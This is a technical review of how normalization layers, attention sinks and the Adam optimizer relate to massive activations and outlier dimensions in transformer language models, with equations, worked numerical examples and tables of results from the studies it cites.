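# Normalization layers, optimizers and the origin of massive activations and outlier dimensions in transformers

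## Normalization layers and the two kinds of extreme activation

Massive activations and outlier dimensions are unusually large numbers inside trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Most of these numbers are similar in size, but a few are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and they tend to appear in the same places whatever the text is about. They make quantization, the storage of a model's numbers in fewer bits, less accurate because one huge value stretches the range the bits must cover and leaves little precision for the rest. They also distort some of the tools researchers use to interpret models. Since 2021, researchers looking for the cause have focused on normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector, and on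 the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

### The residual stream

A transformer first converts each token into a vector of fixed width *d*, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. The vector then passes through alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors. A feed-forward block processes each token separately.

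Neither type of block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(x_i) = x_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(x_j)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. A value that an early block adds to one coordinate stays there until a later block adds the opposite value. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven open model families, a layer (one attention block plus one feed-forward block) tends to partly cancel what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two layers' additions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. After the last block, an output matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

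### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without a gain

A sum of dozens of block outputs can drift to any size, and normalization layers bring it back to a fixed one. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain *g* and bias *b* to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{k} x_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k}(x_k-\mu)^2}$$

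RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k} x_k^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it on the hypothesis that LayerNorm helps training by fixing the vector's size, and that the subtraction of the mean adds little. Their models performed about as well with it, and running time fell by 7% to 64%. The LLaMA and Mistral models use it. With every gain fixed at 1, only the rescaling is left:

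$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

This version puts every vector on a sphere of radius √*d*, and a gain then stretches that sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid. Much of the later argument relies on two consequences. First, multiplying *x* by any positive constant leaves the output unchanged, apart from the negligible effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Second, no entry can be larger than √*d* before the gain, because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length. This limit is 27.7 for a width of 768 and 64 for a width of 4,096.

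### Where the layer sits

Writing *F* for an attention or feed-forward block, four placements matter here.

| Placement | One block | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $y=\mathrm{Norm}(x+F(x))$ | original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | $y=x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, first Gemma |
| Sandwich norm | $y=x+\mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ | Gemma 2 |
| Output-only norm | $y=x+\mathrm{Norm}(F(x))$ | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |

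Pre-norm took over because it is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that a freshly initialized post-norm model has large gradients near its output, so it needs a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts very small and rises slowly. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models could be trained without warm-up, but they need an extra normalization layer after the last block because nothing else fixes the size of the stream before the output matrix. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

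The drawback of pre-norm is that nothing bounds the residual stream between layers. Post-norm normalizes the stream after each addition, so the √*d* limit (times the gain, plus any bias) applies to the stream itself. Under pre-norm, a block can add values of any size to the stream without normalization. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the stream in pre-norm models can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

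Some recent models therefore normalize the outputs of their blocks. Google DeepMind's first *Gemma* (2024) normalized only the inputs, while *Gemma 2* (2024) normalizes both inputs and outputs, with the stated aim of stabilizing training. The Allen Institute for AI's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) normalizes outputs instead of inputs and adds QK-norm, an RMSNorm on the queries and keys inside attention. Neither change gave good results alone, but together they lowered a score for the share of extreme jumps in the gradient's size from 0.108 to 0.069. With output normalization, a single block can add at most √*d* times the gain to any coordinate, although many blocks that push in the same direction can still build up a large value.

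Papers use the names for normalization placement inconsistently. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) coined "Peri-LN" for normalization on both sides of a block and counts OLMo 2 as an example, although OLMo 2's equations have no normalization on the input side. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes the same OLMo design as post-normalization, and Gemma 2's table of design choices lists "post-norm" for a layer that acts before the residual addition. Here, post-norm always means normalizing the residual stream after the addition.

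### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

A massive activation is a single number in the stream, at one token and in one coordinate. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives what it calls a loose definition: the value exceeds 100 in size and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median size in the same hidden state (the stream vectors of all tokens at one layer). In a LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. In this model, the hidden state for a short sentence holds about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive activations. They all lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

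An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large across many tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the LLaMA2 models using a working definition that Tim Dettmers and colleagues gave in 2022. Under this definition, the coordinate's values must exceed 6.0 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 test sequences. Sun and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter model, none of which had massive activations.

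That clean separation is partly a product of the definitions. A coordinate that is enormous at two tokens out of 4,096 and ordinary elsewhere cannot meet the 6% requirement. The count does show that, in these two models, the coordinates with massive activations are unremarkable at most other tokens. A coordinate could meet both definitions, for example with a value of 3,000 at the first token and 20 everywhere else. In MAE ViT-L, an image transformer, the same team found that coordinate 927 was large at all tokens, but they found no massive activations.

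### Measures that do not depend on scale

Cutoffs such as 100 and 6.0 do not transfer well between models. Multiplying a pre-norm model's token embeddings and the final weights of every block by ten makes every value in the stream ten times larger, but each normalization layer divides the factor out again, so the predictions stay the same. The cutoffs therefore depend on a scale that the model's behaviour does not determine. They are most likely to mislead on the small models that researchers can afford to train many times. If the median in such a model is 0.05, an entry of 60 is 1,200 times the median but still misses the threshold of 100. Large models can miss it too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with sandwich norm and QK-norm, whose largest value was 92, which fails the test whatever the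 median is.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, argue for this reason that a measure should ignore the overall scale, and they use two that do. Let $X_{\alpha,j}$ be the value at token α and coordinate *j*, for *n* tokens. Kurtosis starts from the root mean square of each coordinate over the tokens:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\alpha}X_{\alpha,j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

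It equals 1 when all coordinates are equally active and approaches *d* when one coordinate holds everything. The max-to-median ratio works token by token and then combines the results, usually by their mean:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(X)=\operatorname*{mean}_{\alpha}\ \frac{\max_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}{\operatorname{median}_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}$$

It is 1 for a perfectly even vector and has no upper limit.

Neither measure, used this way, distinguishes the two kinds of extreme value. Suppose 128 tokens have vectors of width 768 in which every entry has size 1, with one exception. The exception could be a single entry of 3,000 at one token, or one coordinate that has the value 20 at all 128 tokens.

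| Measure | One entry of 3,000 | One coordinate at 20 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the stream | 752 | 91 |
| Kurtosis after RMSNorm without a gain | 1.05 | 91 |
| Max-to-median ratio, mean over tokens | 24 | 20 |
| Max-to-median ratio, median over tokens | 1 | 20 |

One massive activation at one token is enough to raise the kurtosis of the stream almost to its ceiling of 768. Normalizing each token first, or taking the median token, removes the massive activation from the statistics but leaves the outlier dimension. He et al. measure the stream itself, so the high kurtosis they report as "outlier features" may come from massive activations, outlier dimensions, or both.

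### One huge entry in a vector of 768

Now consider a single token. Its vector has 768 coordinates, one entry is 3,000, and the other 767 have size 1. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3000^2+767}{768}}\approx 108.3$$

so RMSNorm without a gain turns the large entry into about 27.7 and each of the others into about 0.009. Smaller spikes show how quickly the vector gets there.

| Large entry | RMS | Large entry after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm | Kurtosis |
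|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.47 | 20.4 | 0.68 | 224 |
| 300 | 10.9 | 27.6 | 0.092 | 755 |
| 3,000 | 108.3 | 27.7 | 0.009 | 768 |

As the large entry grows from 300 to 3,000, its normalized value barely changes because it is already close to the √768 limit, while the other normalized entries shrink about tenfold. LayerNorm gives almost the same result, but it also subtracts the mean. If the small entries are +1 and −1 in equal measure, a spike of 3,000 raises the mean to 3.9, so all the small entries become negative, with +1 mapped to −0.027 and −1 to −0.045.

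In a pre-norm model, every block and the output matrix receive the stream only through a normalization layer, so the forward pass depends far more on the direction of a token's vector than on its length. Length still affects how easily later blocks can change that direction. In this example, an ordinary token's vector has length 27.7, and a block output of the same length at right angles to it turns it by 45 degrees. The same output turns the vector with the spike by about half a degree. Tokens that share a spike also have vectors that point in similar directions, whatever their other coordinates. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens in LLaMA2-7B.

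### Attention sinks, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head (one of the parallel attention units within a block) must assign all of its weight even when no token contains useful information. Tokens with massive activations are very often sinks, and researchers have repeatedly disagreed about whether one phenomenon requires the other.

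The logit lens shows a model's intermediate predictions. It applies the final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer ℓ, skipping the remaining layers: $\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(x_\ell)$. Because the normalization comes first, a spike in $x_\ell$ affects how much every other coordinate contributes to the logits.

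A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to look for interpretable parts. It approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $x\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i v_i$. Patrawala and colleagues say *k* is usually below 500. Training commonly penalizes squared error, so an entry of 3,000 counts nine million times as much as an entry of 1.

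### Why the coordinate axes should not matter

Extreme values sit in particular coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. This is odd, because an RMSNorm model has no need for particular coordinates. Let *R* be any rotation of the *d*-dimensional space. Rotate all token embeddings by *R*, and multiply the final weights of every block by *R* so that each output comes out rotated as well. Then multiply the input weights *W* of every block, and the model's output matrix, by the inverse rotation $R^{\top}$. A rotation preserves length, so $\mathrm{RMS}(Rx)=\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and without a gain

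$$W R^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(Rx)=W R^{\top}R\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)=W\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

Every block receives the same input values as before and adds a rotated copy of its old output to a rotated stream, leaving the logits unchanged.

Gains break the residual stream's rotational symmetry, because scaling along the axes and then rotating differs from rotating and then scaling. In a pre-norm model this is easy to fix, because a weight matrix follows every normalization layer and, as Shangwen Sun and colleagues point out, can absorb the gain. LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean from every embedding and block output. LayerNorm would have removed that mean anyway, and subtracting it earlier makes LayerNorm equivalent to RMSNorm apart from a bias that the next block can also absorb. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the gain on a block's output acts directly on the residual stream, with no matrix in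 between, so the axes still matter.

Engineers already exploit this symmetry. He et al. describe QuaRot, a quantization method that rotates a trained model in this way to remove its outliers. Applied to the vector above, a suitable rotation spreads the entry of 3,000 over all 768 coordinates, at about 108 each. Kurtosis drops from 768 to about 1, and the model computes the same function as before. The vector's length stays at 3,000, compared with 27.7 for an ordinary token. The length may therefore be useful to the model, but the vector's alignment with a coordinate axis makes no difference to the function the model computes.

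Random initialization does not explain the alignment either. In OLMo 2, for instance, every initial weight comes from the same normal distribution, and weight matrices drawn that way have no preferred direction. Something during training must therefore single out the axes. One possible cause is the gains, which multiply each coordinate separately. Another is Adam, the usual optimizer, which gives every parameter its own step size.

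## 2021 to 2024: extreme activations are found and tied to the first token

The earliest reports concern BERT, a post-norm model that Google trained to fill in masked words. Other groups had already deleted 30 to 40% of the weights in such models without much harm. But *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that zeroing 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters severely degraded its performance.

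### Outlier parameters in BERT

All 48 parameters are gains and biases in the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. Kovaleva and her co-workers counted a coordinate as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. The team disabled a coordinate by setting its gain and bias to zero in all 12 layers, which makes the coordinate zero in every layer's output. The table gives the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, on Wikipedia text. RoBERTa is Facebook's variant of BERT.

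| Model | Intact | All outlier coordinates disabled | Same number of random coordinates disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The size of the parameters explains only part of the damage. When the team zeroed the 24 largest biases in BERT-base and their gains, also 48 parameters in total, the loss rose only to 3.42. The loss rose most when the team disabled the same coordinate in layer after layer. Disabling the outliers in the last layer alone had little effect.

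Further training could also make up for most of the loss. On GLUE, a set of language tests, BERT-base lost up to 44 points when the team disabled both coordinates after adapting the model to a task, but at most 2.9 when they disabled them before adapting it. Google and Hugging Face distribute separate copies of BERT-base whose outliers lie in different coordinates, as one would expect if the choice of coordinate is arbitrary.

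Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these coordinates, so the coordinates are outlier dimensions rather than massive activations. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed them to large gains and biases acting together. That is plausible for a post-norm model, where each layer outputs a normalized vector times a gain plus a bias. It cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found sensitive coordinates in GPT-2, where no LayerNorm acts on a layer's output. Disabling one of these coordinates in the largest GPT-2 they tested raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and disabling six multiplied the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

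The team also trained a smaller BERT from scratch to see when the outliers form. The gain and bias of one coordinate began to drift from those of the others after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall. Learning-rate warm-up ended at about the same point, so the timing does not show what caused the drift.

### A few coordinates dominate similarity scores

Another group came across the same kind of coordinate from a different direction. Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and in GPT-2 and BERT almost any two tokens looked alike by this measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the measure into one term per coordinate:

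$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models of width 768. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a relative of BERT, a single coordinate accounted for 99%. That coordinate averaged 180 in XLNet's last layer, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that both had the value 180 there would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if their other coordinates were unrelated.

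Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the similarity scores closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity hardly affected the predictions. They concluded that these coordinates do not drive the model's behaviour, which seems to contradict the BERT results. The difference probably comes from where each team intervened, since removing BERT's outliers in the last layer also did little harm. The conclusion does not extend to earlier layers, where later experiments found that removing outliers caused severe damage.

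Their plots contain the first clear link between extreme activations and the start of the text. The largest values depended strongly on whether a token came first in the input or was a period. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. This is what one would expect if first tokens share a spike.

### Token frequency and model size

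Periods and separators are common tokens, which suggested that the outliers might come from the training text. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and found that the values in coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how often each token had appeared in the training data. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for 381 and near the input for 308.

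In many BERT heads, nearly every token attends to the same few separators and punctuation marks. When the team disabled the outliers, this pattern vanished from the heads they plotted. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large values in the outlier coordinates also tended to receive more attention.

To check whether frequency is a cause, the team trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. They measured each model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before and after disabling its most harmful outlier.

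| Training text | Intact | Worst outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators as in the first run, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third run supports the frequency explanation, since disabling its outliers did little harm. But that model was also worse before they were disabled, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the result. The second run fits the explanation less well, because it had fewer separators but disabling its outlier did more damage.

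They nevertheless concluded that outliers come from skewed word frequencies and not from the transformer architecture itself. That conclusion did not hold for massive activations, which two teams eliminated in 2024 by changing the attention mechanism without changing the training text. Token frequency may still influence which tokens acquire extreme values.

Extreme activations became a clear practical problem when engineers tried to run much larger models in 8-bit arithmetic, which represents values as integers from −127 to 127. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state described earlier, scaling the largest value, 2,622, to fit that range would make each step about 20.6. Any value with magnitude below about 10.3 would then round to zero, leaving only about 100 of the 40,000 values nonzero.

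*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) solved the problem for outlier dimensions by multiplying them in 16-bit precision. It multiplies the remaining values, more than 99.9% of the total, in 8-bit precision, with a separate scale for each row and column. This halved the memory needed to run a model without losing accuracy in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

Dettmers and colleagues described the outliers as emergent, meaning that they appear as models grow, but there is no sharp size cutoff. Outlier coordinates had already been reported in BERT-small in 2021, and He and colleagues (2024) did not find the expected threshold in their training runs.

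### The same huge values in every text

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues shifted the focus from whole coordinates to single values. They examined the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, OPT, Phi and GPT-2 families and found massive activations in all of them. The largest value was 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Each model had massive activations in only a few coordinates, and most remained after further training for chat.

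Models differ in which tokens carry these values:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does.
- In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break does as well.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, so do other punctuation marks and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The abrupt jump means that a single block adds most of the value, and later work traced this to early feed-forward blocks.

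These extreme values also barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each, the value largest in magnitude in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. For values of ordinary size, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

Sun's team then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 69% to 37%. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm.

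Replacing each massive activation with its average over many texts left the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity unchanged at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values being large but not on their small variations. Sun and colleagues describe the massive activations as biases, fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input.

Some image transformers behave the same way. In CLIP ViT-L, an image model from OpenAI, zeroing the two largest values caused a large drop in accuracy, but setting them to their averages did not. The extreme values appear at patches whose position varies from image to image, so the link to the first position is specific to models that read text from left to right.

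### A wider test in 2025

Sun's team ran the zeroing test on only two language models. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated it on many more in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, using the same thresholds but placing the usual start-of-text marker before each passage, which the earlier study had mostly left out. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models.

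| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B changed perplexity by less than 1%. The activations behaved like constants in all these models, but the models could work without them.

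Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which models would break when massive activations were zeroed. The damage tended to be worst in models where these activations rise within the first few layers and then stay flat. In Falcon 2 11B, they rise in several steps. Zeroing an activation once, where it first appears, does not prevent later layers from adding to it again, so a small effect in such a model is weak evidence that the activation is useless.

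OLMo 2 7B, which normalizes the output of each block, had no massive activations, while the earlier OLMo-7B did. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that normalization made the difference. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses sandwich norm, the largest values grew steadily through the layers instead of levelling off. Without the start-of-text marker, the first-generation Gemma 7B and both Gemma 2 models had no massive activations, and their predictions got worse.

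### Where unused attention goes

The leading explanation for a large constant at the first token starts from softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones, for example, should ideally add nothing to the residual stream at a token that is not a bracket. Its output can come close to zero only if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value vector is tiny. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it.

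*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to two papers from 2023. Xiao and colleagues described the pattern in large models and introduced the term "attention sink". Bondarenko and colleagues, who were working on quantization, connected outliers with heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. They suspected a combination of softmax, residual connections and LayerNorm.

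The arithmetic shows why this combination could produce extreme values. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. For one token to receive 99% of the weight while 1,000 others share the rest equally, its score must exceed theirs by

$$\ln(99\times 1000)\approx 11.5$$

A spike helps to create that gap because tokens with the same spike have nearly the same vector after normalization. This makes their key nearly constant, so training can align the queries of other tokens with it.

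In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values have smaller norms than those of other tokens. The first token still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Because its values are small, this attention adds little to the output.

Bondarenko's team proposed two changes that would let a head add nothing without a sink. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside it:

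$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \gamma\le 0,\ \zeta\ge 1$$

If ζ is 1, γ is −0.03 and a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight of 0.001 becomes 1.03 × 0.001 − 0.03. This is negative, so clipping sets it to zero and the head adds nothing, without any score having to be large. The second change, gated attention, multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, and a number near zero switches the head off.

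### Giving the model an explicit sink

If massive activations exist to create a constant key and value, a model that has these built in should not need them. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra learned key **k**′ and value **v**′ that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

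Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and *d* is the width of a head's vectors. The team trained three small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned extra token at the start of every passage, and one had the extra keys and values. All three reached the same validation score. The first two developed massive activations, but the third did not. Most of the third model's attention went to the added key, even in the first layer.

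Massive activations remained when the team instead fixed both the extra key and the extra value at zero, added only a constant value, or lengthened the queries and keys by one learned entry.

Owen and colleagues reproduced the main result in a longer GPT-2 training run of 50 billion tokens. The largest values shrank, but throughout training the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that the earlier comparison had not included. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the extra keys and values did not reduce the largest value, which was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the added key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start-of-text marker.

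The failure is less clear relative to the median activation, which also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1. If the maximum and median describe the same layer, their ratio fell from about 1,770 to 490, below the 1,000-fold threshold in the definition that Owen's team had adopted.

The team also replaced every normalization layer in that model with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each entry separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its size. The largest value dropped to 47, and average benchmark accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Attention still gathered on the first token, though less strongly. This suggests that an attention sink can exist without massive activations, but the team also changed the scale of the initial weights and of the embeddings, so the two runs are not matched.

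Another method, which rescales the weight matrices during training to control their variance, reduced the largest value to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%. So these values can be at least somewhat smaller without lowering benchmark accuracy.

### Why the first token

Gu and colleagues ran a much larger set of controlled comparisons. Their baseline was a pre-norm LLaMA-style model with 10 layers, a width of 768 and about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, trained on 5 billion tokens. To measure sinks, they averaged the attention that the first token receives in each head over all *T* positions of a passage:

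$$\alpha=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}$$

$A_{i,1}$ is the weight that token *i* gives to the first token. A head counts as having a sink if α exceeds 0.3, and the score is the percentage of heads that do. The team computed the score on 100 passages of 64 tokens each. The baseline scored 18.18%, and the sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They also found sinks even in a released model with 14 million parameters.

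The meaning of the first token matters little to the attention sink. Replacing that token with a random one throughout training raised the score to 27.03%. Putting one fixed token second in every training passage moved the sink to that position, where it appeared in 69% of heads.

The first token differs from the others because it can attend only to itself. A test with one word repeated many times shows this. LLaMA models use position only when a head compares queries with keys, so if every token is the same, all the value vectors are identical and any weighted average of them is that same vector. Every token therefore has the same residual stream as the first one, including its massive activations. Since no token differs from the rest, the sink score of LLaMA2-7B falls from 92% to zero.

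GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the token's embedding at each position, so repeated words do not become identical. In the largest GPT-2, swapping the vectors for the first and fifth positions moved the sink to the fifth token.

The team also tested which part of an explicit sink does the work.

| Change to the attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss | Massive activations |
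|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | 3.73 | yes |
| Learned extra key and value | 0.04% | 3.72 | no |
| Learned extra key, value fixed at zero | 0.00% | 3.72 | no |
| Extra value only | 17.53% | 3.73 | yes |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax, weights free to add up to any total | 0.44% | 3.70 | no |

The third row supports the idea that heads need a way to add nothing. A sink whose value is always zero works just as well here, although Sun's team had described the sink as a source of useful constant output. When Gu's team fixed the extra value at a large non-zero vector, attention went back to the first token and massive activations returned. The key still has to be learned, which may be why fixing both the key and the value at zero had failed in GPT-2.

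In the last row, the attention weights no longer have to add up to one, and both phenomena disappear. The result held in a model with a billion parameters, where the sink score dropped from 45.11% to 2.46% and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

### The same model with post-norm

In one of these comparisons, Gu and colleagues trained the same model with post-norm instead of pre-norm, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.18% to 13.54%. The drop is too small to credit to post-norm with confidence. Halving the number of heads lowered the share to 10.68%, and using a different activation function in the feed-forward blocks lowered it to 13.88%.

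In the pre-norm model, the massive activations were in the residual stream and passed from layer to layer. In the post-norm model, they appeared in the sum of the stream and the block's output, just before normalization, but not in the vector passed to the next layer.

Part of this follows from how the team looked for massive activations. They compared the length of the first token's vector with the average length of the others. Normalization without a gain gives every vector the same length, so this comparison cannot show whether the normalized vector still has one dominant entry. In the earlier example, normalization would reduce the spike of 3,000 to 27.7, which is too small to count as a massive activation, but a pre-norm block would have received the same normalized input.

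## 2023 to 2025: experiments that blame the Adam optimizer

Attention sinks may explain why a model produces a large constant at the first token, but not why that constant lies in one or two coordinates instead of spreading over all of them, or why some coordinates are also large at ordinary tokens. An RMSNorm transformer computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream, so the preference for particular coordinates probably arises during training, and several teams traced it to Adam.

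### Why the axes matter to Adam

Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient *g* from the weights. Its usual form is SGD, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of text. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

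The squaring, the square root and the division act on each weight separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the corrected averages are *g* and *g*², so dividing the first by the square root of the second gives +1 or −1 for every weight, and a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

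Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (1, 0.1). Without η and the minus sign, SGD's step is (1, 0.1) and Adam's is (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.78, −0.64) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes.

| Axes used for the calculation | SGD | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Turned by 45 degrees, step turned back | (1, 0.1) | (1.41, 0) |

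SGD gives the same answer for any rotation *Q*. In rotated coordinates the weights are *Q*θ and the gradient is *Qg*, so the next weights are

$$Q\theta_t-\eta\,Qg_t=Q(\theta_t-\eta g_t)=Q\theta_{t+1}$$

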